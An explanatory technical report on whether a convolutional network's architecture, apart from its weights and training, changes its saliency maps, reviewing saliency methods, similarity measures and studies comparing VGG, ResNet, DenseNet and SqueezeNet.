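# Does the architecture of a convolutional network change its saliency maps, and how can that be tested apart from weights and training data?

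## What is a saliency map, and what can make two maps differ?

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an image by its importance to a neural network's output. When a network labels a photograph "gazelle", the map for that label should give the highest scores to the pixels that contributed most to it, which are ideally on the animal. Developers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or on something in the background. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis.

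A saliency map depends on the network as well as the image. Two networks can give the same photograph the same correct label and still produce different maps. The difference might come from their architectures, the random weights they started training with, or their training data, and looking at the two maps isn't enough to tell which.

This report is about convolutional neural networks, the standard tool for image classification in the 2010s. A network's architecture is its fixed design: its layers, connections, padding, strides and activation functions. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Each training run starts from different random weights, so two runs of the same architecture on the same data end with different weights.

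### How a convolutional network scores an image

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, often 224 by 224 pixels. Each layer takes a stack of grids and produces a new stack. The grids inside the network are called feature maps.

Most of the layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of weights, a filter, across the incoming grids, multiplies each value under the window by the weight that lies over it, and adds up the products. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, give the standard formula, which for position (i, j) of new feature map o comes to

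$$c_{i,j,o} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h}\sum_{w}\sum_{u} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\; f_{ri+h,\,rj+w,\,u}\Big)$$

Here f holds the incoming feature maps, u indexes them, h and w index the rows and columns of the window, and θ stands for the weights. The same weights apply at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge on the left of the picture responds to the same edge on the right. ReLU, the usual activation function, is max(a, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one linear operation.

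The number r is the stride, the distance the window moves at each step. A stride of 2 halves the width and height of the feature maps. Pooling layers also shrink the maps, but they have no weights. They keep the largest value in each small window (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). As the maps shrink, each unit in later layers depends on a larger part of the photograph, called its receptive field. Stacking convolutions also widens the receptive field, but more slowly. Two 3×3 convolutions in a row cover 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7.

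Near the border, the window extends past the edge of the grid. Zero padding fills the gap with zeros so that the output stays the same size as the input. Without it, every 3×3 convolution would trim a row or column from each side, and enough layers would shrink the grid to nothing. But padding also makes units near the border compute partly on zeros that aren't from the photograph.

The classifier head follows the last convolution and turns the feature maps into one number per class, called the logit. Some heads consist of fully connected layers, with a separate weight for every position in every feature map. Others begin with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean and so discards the position information. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

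### Four families of architecture

The relevant comparisons mostly involve four families of convolutional networks published between 2014 and 2016. These networks are small enough to train many times, which is important.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which are a plain chain of 3×3 convolutions with stride 1 and one pixel of zero padding. Five max-pooling layers downsample the feature maps, and three fully connected layers form the head.

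Plain chains of layers much deeper than VGG train badly. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) addressed this with skip connections, which carry a block's input x past its layers and add it to their output F(x), so the block outputs F(x) + x. Their ResNets downsample mostly through convolutions of stride 2 and end in global average pooling and a single fully connected layer.

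*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, which concatenates feature maps (places them side by side) where ResNet adds them. Within a block, each layer receives the concatenated feature maps of all earlier layers. Between blocks, average pooling halves the height and width of the feature maps.

Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) designed SqueezeNet to have few weights, and it matched the accuracy of the older AlexNet with a fiftieth as many. Its building block, the Fire module, squeezes its input into a few feature maps with 1×1 filters, then expands them with a mix of 1×1 and 3×3 filters. The network downsamples late. Instead of fully connected layers, it ends with a 1×1 convolution that makes one feature map per class, and the mean of each map is that class's logit.

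| | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 11 to 19 | 18 to 152 | 121 to 264 | 18 |
| Connections | plain chain | skip connections, added | skip connections, concatenated | chain of Fire modules |
| Main downsampling | max pooling | convolutions of stride 2 | average pooling | max pooling, late |
| Head | three fully connected layers | average pooling, one fully connected layer | average pooling, one fully connected layer | 1×1 convolution, average pooling |
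| Grid of the last convolutional layer | 14×14 | 7×7 | 7×7 | 13×13 |

Replacing VGG with ResNet changes every row of the table at once, so a difference between their maps is no evidence about skip connections in particular. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a cleaner pair to compare, a plain 34-layer network and a copy with skip connections added. The two have the same depth, width and number of weights.

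### Six ways to compute a map

A saliency method is a procedure that computes a map from a network and an image. S_c(x) is the logit of class c on image x, and x_i is one of the image's input values.

The input gradient measures how fast the logit changes as one input value changes:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient by comparison with a linear model. If the score were w·x + b, the size of each weight w_i would give the importance of input i. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their map took the absolute values of the gradient and kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel.

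They used the logit and left the probability aside, because a class can gain probability merely through a fall in the scores of other classes. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, add a more practical reason. The gradient of the probability p_c is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j\Big)$$

and this goes to zero as p_c approaches either 0 or 1. A very confident network would give an almost blank map.

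Gradient times input multiplies each gradient value by the input value it belongs to:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Because the photograph is part of the product, its edges can appear in the map even when the gradient has none. An input value of zero also always scores zero, so if black is zero, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the network relied on it.

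Both formulas share a weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 its output climbs from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′ (usually black) to the actual one:

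$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

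SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance. Raw gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that no person could tell apart. They showed as much for one pixel along one very short path. Their method makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} E(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

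Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well on the images tested, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. E can be any gradient-based method, but in what follows it is the input gradient.

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced, changes the backward pass that computes the gradient. Take one ReLU with input a, and let r be the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the way back. The ordinary gradient passes r on if a is positive and passes zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation also requires r to be positive:

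$$r_{\text{grad}} = \mathbf{1}_{a>0}\; r, \qquad r_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}_{a>0}\,\mathbf{1}_{r>0}\; r$$

For three ReLUs with inputs 1, 3 and −2 and arriving signals 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1, the gradient passes on 0.4, −0.5 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes on 0.4, 0 and 0. Because guided backpropagation drops negative signals at every ReLU in the network, its result is generally no longer the derivative of the score. Its maps are crisp but nearly the same for every class, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues showed in *Grad-CAM* (2016) with a picture of a cat and a dog.

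Grad-CAM, their own method, stops the backward pass at a chosen convolutional layer, normally the last. Let A^k be the k-th feature map of that layer and Z its number of positions. Each feature map gets a weight, the mean gradient of the logit over its positions, and the saliency map is the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

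The resulting map has the same grid as the chosen layer, and software then enlarges it to the size of the photograph. One cell covers about 16×16 pixels in VGG and 32×32 in ResNet or DenseNet, so the architecture makes the latter two maps coarser regardless of what the networks have learned. The network's head also affects the map. Where global average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, the weights α equal that linear layer's weights up to a constant and are the same for every image. In VGG, the gradients that determine α pass back through three fully connected layers, and α varies from image to image.

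### The function and the route to it

Input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad depend only on the function from image to logits, because a function's derivatives don't depend on how the network computes the function. Two networks with equal outputs on all inputs therefore get equal maps, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because both methods use what happens in internal layers. For example, ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are the same function, with slope 1 for positive x. In the longer version, the signals that reach the two ReLUs on the way back are 2 and −1. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and gives a score of 2, compared with 1 for the shorter version. Grad-CAM's map can also differ because its formula includes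 the feature maps A^k, which the function does not determine.

The architecture can still affect the input gradient because, as Woerl and colleagues point out, architecture and initial weights influence which function the network learns. If two networks have different input gradients on an image, they compute different functions around that image, whereas if only their guided backpropagation maps differ, they may be computing the same function through different intermediate steps.

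### Everything a map depends on

Woerl and colleagues list six influences: architecture, initial weights, training procedure, training data, input image and saliency method. Let 𝒜 be the architecture, θ₀ the initial weights, D the data and T the training procedure, which covers the optimiser, the learning rate and the random order of the images. Training produces the final weights θ = T(θ₀, D), and the map for class c is

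$$M = E\big(f_{\mathcal{A},\,T(\theta_0, D)},\; x,\; c\big)$$

The saliency method E alone can change the map a great deal. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows maps from one trained VGG-16 for a photograph of a dog beside a book, which the network labels "greyhound". The input gradient and SmoothGrad mark the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the book. E also includes display choices, such as whether to take absolute values or to cap the few extreme pixels that would otherwise turn the rest of the map black.

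Isolating 𝒜 would mean holding all the other terms fixed, which is easy for the image, the data and the method but impossible for the initial weights. The commonly used 16-layer VGG has 138 million weights and SqueezeNet has about 1.2 million, so they cannot start from the same weights. One can only draw each network's initial weights several times by the same rule and compare the two collections of maps. An architecture effect, a difference between maps that follows the architecture, therefore has to exceed the difference between training runs of one architecture. This is a demanding requirement, since for input gradients the variation between runs can be larger than what the runs have in common.

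Differences in training procedure are easier to overlook. Many comparisons use pretrained networks whose original training procedures differed. VGG started from a learning rate of 0.01 and used dropout, which randomly silences units during training. Its deeper versions also initialised some layers with weights from a shallower VGG that was already trained. ResNet started from a learning rate of 0.1 and used no dropout, but it did use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. SqueezeNet started from a learning rate of 0.04. A difference between the maps of such networks therefore combines the effects of 𝒜, T and θ₀.

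Woerl and colleagues averaged maps over many runs to remove the effect of the random start. They kept the architecture fixed, partly because nobody knows which architectures to average over.

### Three separate questions

"Does the architecture change the map?" can mean several things, and an answer to one is easily taken for an answer to another.

One can compare the maps of different architectures while their weights are still random. The map is then E(f with weights θ₀, x, c), and the terms T and D drop out, so any consistent difference must come from the design together with the rule for drawing the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the architecture as a prior, meaning that a network's design shapes its internal representation before it has learned anything.

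Another question is whether two architectures produce different maps after training on the same data by the same procedure, which is what users of saliency maps would mostly care about. A difference after training is little evidence that the untrained networks' maps also differ, because training might have created it, for instance by leading one architecture to rely on texture and another on shape.

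Another question is whether a difference between untrained networks persists after training. Showing this requires finding the same difference, in the same direction, before and after training. Finding some difference at each stage is not enough, because the two differences may not be the same. For example, untrained networks of one architecture might give higher scores to the middle of the image than those of another, while after training the two differ only in how grainy their maps are.

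### Measuring how alike two maps are

All three questions require a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used four such measures, and much of the later work relies on them.

Rank correlation, Spearman's measure, orders the n pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. If d_i is the difference between pixel i's two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

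Rank correlation is 1 when two maps order the pixels the same way, −1 when the orders are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. It can be computed on the signed scores or on their absolute values. If two maps differ only in the sign of every score, the signed version gives −1 and the absolute version gives 1. The absolute version therefore measures agreement about which pixels are important, regardless of the direction of their effect. Both versions give the same result for Grad-CAM, because its final ReLU leaves no negative scores.

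Rank correlation takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps, 5 pixels wide in this case, by their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, and averages the result over the whole map:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. SSIM depends on the scale of the scores, so the maps must first be rescaled to a common range, here −1 to 1.

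The last of the four measures compares edges. It divides each map into cells of 16×16 pixels, records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell (a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG), and computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. Two maps that trace the same outlines score high even if they highlight different outlines most strongly.

To estimate the scores expected by chance, Adebayo and colleagues compared the input-gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. The highest chance score in any of their checks was 0.078, for HOG between two maps of uniform noise. But real saliency maps are smoother than noise, and two smooth maps can score well above zero even if they have little else in common.

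## Do trained networks of different architectures give different maps?

Trained networks of different architectures give different maps, often very different ones. But most studies trained each network only once, so they can't show whether the difference exceeds the variation between training runs of the same architecture.

### How far two runs of one architecture differ

Woerl and colleagues measured this variation in 2023. For each architecture and dataset they trained 30 networks that differed only in their initial weights and in the random choices made during training. They then computed all 30 maps for each test photograph. If μ is the average of those maps and σ the standard deviation at each pixel, their signal-to-noise ratio is

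$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A ratio of 1 means that the shared part of the maps is as large as the part that changes from run to run.

The table gives the average ratios for two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes, here at 128×128 pixels).

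| | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet101, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet18, Imagenette | ResNet101, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
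| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |

For input gradients, the noise was roughly twice the signal. On some photographs, including one of a golf ball, individual networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped.

The ratio is easier to picture as a similarity between two maps. Write each run's map as μ plus noise that is independent of the other runs. On average, the noise then contributes nothing to the product of two maps, so their expected cosine similarity (1 if the maps are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated) is about

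$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

A ratio of 0.59 corresponds to a similarity of 0.26, and a ratio of 0.44 to 0.16. This limits what we can learn by comparing single networks. Even if VGG19 and ResNet18 had the same average input-gradient map for every Imagenette photograph, one VGG19 and one ResNet18 would score only about 0.26 against each other, so a score that low would not be evidence of an architecture effect.

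Grad-CAM looks far more repeatable in the table, partly because its maps have no negative scores, so even unrelated maps have a positive average. Maps filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 would reach a ratio of 1.73, higher than several of the Grad-CAM values. The Grad-CAM rows are therefore not directly comparable with the gradient rows, although Grad-CAM maps also varied less when Woerl and colleagues inspected them by eye.

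The table doesn't give a stable ranking of architectures either. With SmoothGrad, ResNet101 was the most repeatable of the three networks on CIFAR-10 and the least repeatable on Imagenette. VGG19 showed the reverse, although on Imagenette it also had a different activation function, softplus, which is a smooth version of ReLU. That change can't explain why the two ResNets switched order. Some orderings held on both datasets. VGG19 scored below both ResNets in both Grad-CAM rows, and ResNet18 had the highest input-gradient ratio, though its lead over VGG19 on Imagenette was only 0.004.

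Training procedure matters about as much as architecture. When Woerl and colleagues retrained ResNet18 on Imagenette with a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule, the input-gradient ratio rose from 0.59 to 0.79. That change is larger than any gap between architectures in the input-gradient row, although they considered the two values similar. In a separate comparison, giving every ResNet18 the same initial weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83. Much of the variation therefore comes from random choices made during training, after the weights are initialised.

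To find out which part of the design matters, Woerl and colleagues also built small networks to classify pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, changing one part at a time. The simplest network had one 3×3 convolution followed by a linear classifier. They varied the number of convolutions from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, and switched ReLU and max pooling on or off. They trained 20 networks for every combination.

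Input gradients were more repeatable in wider networks and less repeatable in deeper ones. The ratio measuring repeatability grew roughly with the square root of the number of filters, as it would if each filter added an independent estimate to an average. Adding any nonlinear step reduced repeatability the most, and ReLU and max pooling had similar effects. These results are good evidence that architecture affects how much maps vary between runs, at least in very small networks. The experiment did not test whether architecture also changes the average map.

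A more recent observation about depth seems to suggest the opposite. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained with the same protocol, using maps of how individual pixels contribute to a training image's influence on a prediction. The ResNet-50 maps looked slightly less sensitive to noise, which the paper puts down to greater depth and larger receptive fields. But this is a judgement by eye on one network of each kind, and it concerns speckle within a map rather than variation between runs.

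### Runs and architectures side by side

The ratios above compare each architecture only with itself. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) also compares two different architectures. Arun and colleagues trained DenseNet121 once and InceptionV3, a convolutional network built from modules of parallel filters, twice. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in one set of chest X-rays and pneumonia in another. For each X-ray, they computed the SSIM between the maps of the two InceptionV3 runs, and between the maps of InceptionV3 and DenseNet121.

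The paper tested eight saliency methods, two of which are new to this report. XRAI sums integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, and Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The table shows which pair of networks had the more similar maps, with the two SSIM values where the paper gives both.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | two runs | two runs |
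| Integrated gradients | two runs | two runs |
| Guided backpropagation | two runs | two runs |
| Guided Grad-CAM | two runs | two runs |
| XRAI | two runs (0.643 against 0.487) | two runs (0.836 against 0.754) |
| Grad-CAM | no difference reported | two runs |
| SmoothGrad | two architectures | two runs (0.270 against 0.184) |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | two architectures | two runs |

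On pneumonia, the gap between architectures was larger than the gap between runs for all eight methods. On pneumothorax, it was larger for five methods, while the gap between runs was larger for both versions of SmoothGrad.

Changing the architecture added a difference that was small compared with the one already present between runs of the same architecture. Two SmoothGrad maps of the same pneumonia X-ray had a similarity score of only 0.270 when both came from InceptionV3, so changing the architecture could not lower the score by much. XRAI's maps were the most similar in both comparisons, perhaps because adding up scores over regions hides small differences.

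Arun and colleagues also measured how similar one network's maps are for two randomly chosen X-rays. For SmoothGrad on pneumothorax, this similarity was 0.314, higher than the 0.176 between two InceptionV3 runs on the same X-ray. A SmoothGrad map seems to contain a pattern specific to the individual network, whatever the image shows. XRAI did better on pneumonia, where the similarity was 0.754 between architectures and 0.646 between different X-rays. On pneumothorax, however, its similarity between architectures was 0.487, below the 0.631 between different X-rays.

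Accuracy and grid size don't explain this result. The networks were about equally accurate. On pneumothorax, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect classifier) was 0.889 and 0.907 for the two InceptionV3 runs and 0.909 for DenseNet121. Grad-CAM had a 10×10 grid in both architectures. However, the learning rates differed slightly, at 0.0001 for InceptionV3 and 0.00007 for DenseNet121.

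The starting weights are a bigger problem. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer, so the two InceptionV3 runs shared almost all their starting weights, while DenseNet121's came from a separate ImageNet training run. This makes the gap between runs smaller than it would be with random starting weights, and it adds the randomness of ImageNet training to the gap between architectures. There was also only one pair of runs. The reported significance levels account for variation between X-rays but not between training runs, so they don't show whether a third InceptionV3 run would have agreed with the first two as well as they agreed with each other.

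The choice of similarity measure affects which method looks most consistent. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used rank correlation instead of SSIM in a shorter paper on the pneumonia data, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*. With rank correlation, Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across the two architectures, ahead of XRAI, and the two versions of SmoothGrad again gave the least similar.

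A newer study, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026), has more networks but a similar weakness. To predict how authentic AI-generated images seem to people, Re Depaolini and Hasson used six pretrained networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, which is a ResNet trained without labels. They trained ten small prediction heads on top of each network, with different random starts and data splits. They then compared the maps for 138 test images, both among the ten versions of each architecture and between architectures. To compare architectures, they first averaged each architecture's ten maps for each image, which should remove most of the noise from the heads.

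Maps within an architecture were mostly stable, especially for EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. Agreement between architectures was generally weak, even where the predictions were about equally good. But the pretrained part of each network stayed frozen, so its ten versions had identical feature maps and differed only in their heads. This makes them much closer to one training run than to ten, and the randomness of pretraining affects only the comparison between architectures. The networks had also learned somewhat different things. The correlation between predictions and human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, and the two VGG networks mainly tracked image quality.

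The study shows that networks with similar accuracy can give very different maps, which is enough reason to distrust an explanation based on only one of them. This finding is weaker evidence that architecture causes the differences.

### Can one network use another's map?

Two networks' saliency maps can differ pixel by pixel and still highlight regions that both networks can use to classify the image. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, tested for this with a method they call cross-testing. They start with a blurred copy of the photograph and restore its pixels in the order that network A's map ranks them, recording network B's confidence in the class as they go. The score is B's average confidence, rescaled so that the fully blurred image counts as 0 and the full image as 1. If B's confidence rises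 early, the regions that matter to A are also useful to B.

All the maps came from iGOS++, a method that searches for a small mask with a large effect on the output. They all had a resolution of 28×28, so differences in grid size can't explain the results. The networks included VGG19, the original ResNet-50, three copies of ResNet-50 (C1, C2 and D) trained with newer recipes that alter the training images more heavily, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers. Each column of the table is a source of maps, and each row is a network that was given the restored pixels.

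| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 C1 | ResNet-50 C2 | ResNet-50 D | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.786 | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.651 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.880 | 0.926 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.839 | 0.719 |
| ResNet-50 C1 | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.852 | 0.745 |

In the second row, the original ResNet-50 scored 0.880 with maps from VGG19, but only 0.821 to 0.839 with maps from other ResNet-50s. On this measure, changing the training recipe made more difference than changing the architecture. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the networks by similarity, VGG19 and the original ResNet-50 fell into one cluster and the three newer ResNet-50s into another.

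But cross-testing measures similarity only indirectly. Maps from the older networks scored well on nearly every network, perhaps because those networks rely on a few features that the others also use. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with Score-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 scored slightly higher with VGG19's maps (0.767) than with its own (0.752). A high score can therefore mean that a map is generally good at locating the object, rather than that two networks would produce the same map.

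A second experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues divided each photograph into a 7×7 grid and searched for the smallest sets of patches that preserve at least 90 per cent of the network's confidence. VGG19 had on average 6.93 such sets per image, with 7.17 patches each, and the original ResNet-50 had 6.76 sets with 7.28 patches. They also trained a ResNet-50 three times with another newer recipe and found standard deviations between runs of 0.33 sets and 0.13 patches. Judged by those deviations, VGG19 and the original ResNet-50 differ by no more than ordinary variation between runs. The C1, C2 and D recipes, by contrast, gave 9.5 to 11.0 sets of about six patches.

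ConvNeXt behaved differently from the older networks, and Jiang and colleagues changed its design one part at a time. They counted how many smaller subsets of those patches kept half the confidence. Shrinking ConvNeXt's filters to 3×3 lowered the count from 5,360 to 3,090. Replacing its layer normalisation, which rescales values across feature maps, with batch normalisation, which treats each feature map separately, lowered it further to 673. Accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 82.1 per cent.

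These controlled changes to an architecture had a large effect on how a network combines evidence, although each variant seems to have had only one run. They had less effect on where the evidence lies. In cross-testing, the ConvNeXt variants still clustered together, whichever normalisation they used. Normalisation also made almost no difference to repeatability in Woerl and colleagues' experiments, where ResNet18 had a ratio of 0.694 with batch normalisation and 0.702 with instance normalisation.

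*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about VGG and ResNet, finding that VGG16 and VGG19 largely used the same pixels while ResNet50 used different ones. It makes maps by passing the output score back through the network and dividing it among the inputs of each layer. It then tests how accurately one network classifies an image from the pixels most relevant to another. Even with 99 per cent of ResNet50's most relevant pixels, the VGG networks were only 82 per cent accurate.

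But the networks often gave the same photograph different labels. VGG16 and VGG19 gave the same label to 1,464 of the 2,000 test images, compared with 1,178 for VGG16 and ResNet50. A map explains one label, so two networks that give an image different labels would likely produce different maps. A fair comparison would use only the images that the networks label the same way, or compute every network's map for the same class.

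### Which architecture finds the object best?

Some studies compare each network's maps with an outside standard, such as a box a person drew around the object. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) did this for 12 networks with five architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. Each architecture had two pretrained versions, one from standard training and one from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The other two networks were ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of normal and altered images.

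In one of their tests, a map counts as a success if a box computed from it overlaps enough with the human-drawn box. The success rates below are averages over eight saliency methods and, for each architecture, 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly.

| Architecture | Accuracy, standard training | Success rate, standard training | Success rate, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
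| AlexNet | 56.6% | 43.8% | 41.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 45.7% | 52.1% |

With standard training, the best and worst architectures differed by 7.1 points in their success rate at finding the object. Switching ResNet-50 from standard to adversarial training changed its success rate by 7.2 points. GoogLeNet ranked first with standard training, but ResNet-50 did with adversarial training. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate network but ranked fourth with standard training, so the more accurate networks weren't always better at finding the object.

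Nourelahi and colleagues recommend ResNet-50 because it had the best average rank over four tests. Two of those tests measure how confidence changes as important pixels are added or deleted, and the results depend heavily on how confident the network is to begin with. Across networks, the correlation between average confidence and the deletion test score was 0.88. They advise against using these two tests to compare networks with different confidence levels, which weakens a ranking that includes them.

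The study used a single pretrained network for each combination of architecture and training method, so it can't estimate how much the success rates vary between training runs. It also can't show whether two networks' maps are alike, because one map can locate a dog by marking its head and another by marking its legs.

### A difference that came from the choice of layer

Grad-CAM and its relatives normally use the last convolutional layer, which differs between architectures. An experiment by Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, shows how much this can matter. For each photograph, they computed one map for the network's first-choice label and another for its second choice, then measured how far the top 5 per cent of pixels overlapped. They considered a method insensitive to the class if the overlap was typically half or more.

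Williamson and colleagues tested pretrained versions of ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large. On ImageNet, all six methods in the study passed on DenseNet, but five of them failed on at least one of the other networks. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. The team also trained DenseNet-201 five times on CIFAR-100, and every run passed, so passing looked like a stable property of the architecture.

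They then computed the maps at DenseNet's final normalisation layer, just before the classifier head. Grad-CAM and three of the other methods now failed, although the network's weights and outputs had not changed.

Williamson and colleagues attribute the earlier success to sparse, selective features. Fewer than 20 feature maps per class were active in DenseNet's last convolutional layer, compared with several hundred in the other networks. A simpler explanation for the low number is that each layer in a DenseNet-201 block adds only 32 feature maps to the stack it receives, and the stack contains 1,920 by the end of the network. DenseNet's last convolutional layer therefore holds a small fraction of what the classifier uses, whereas the last layer of VGG or ResNet holds all of it. A Grad-CAM map from DenseNet's last convolutional layer is not really comparable with one from ResNet's.

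The maps also differ in resolution. The top 5 per cent of a 7×7 grid is two or three cells, while for VGG's 14×14 grid it is about ten. Only DenseNet had several runs, so the study could not measure how much results vary between runs for the other three architectures.

### SqueezeNet

There is very little evidence on SqueezeNet. Only one study in this section, *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2024), included it, and the study's main subject was the effect of storing a network's numbers less precisely. It used one pretrained version of each of six networks and one saliency method, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. It compared the maps for 10,000 ImageNet photographs with another neural network's predictions of where people would look.

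| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | SqueezeNet | MobileNet-V2 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with predicted human attention | 0.298 | 0.260 | 0.312 | 0.259 | 0.425 | 0.335 |
| Correlation with the network's own map after rounding to 8 bits | 0.875 | 0.609 | 0.560 | 0.893 | 0.755 | 0.463 |

In the first row, SqueezeNet and ResNet-50 have practically equal scores, but this does not show that their maps are similar. Two maps that each have a correlation of 0.26 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.86 to 1. Kerkouri and colleagues did not compare the networks' maps with each other, so we cannot tell from their figures whether SqueezeNet marks the same regions as ResNet-50 or completely different ones.

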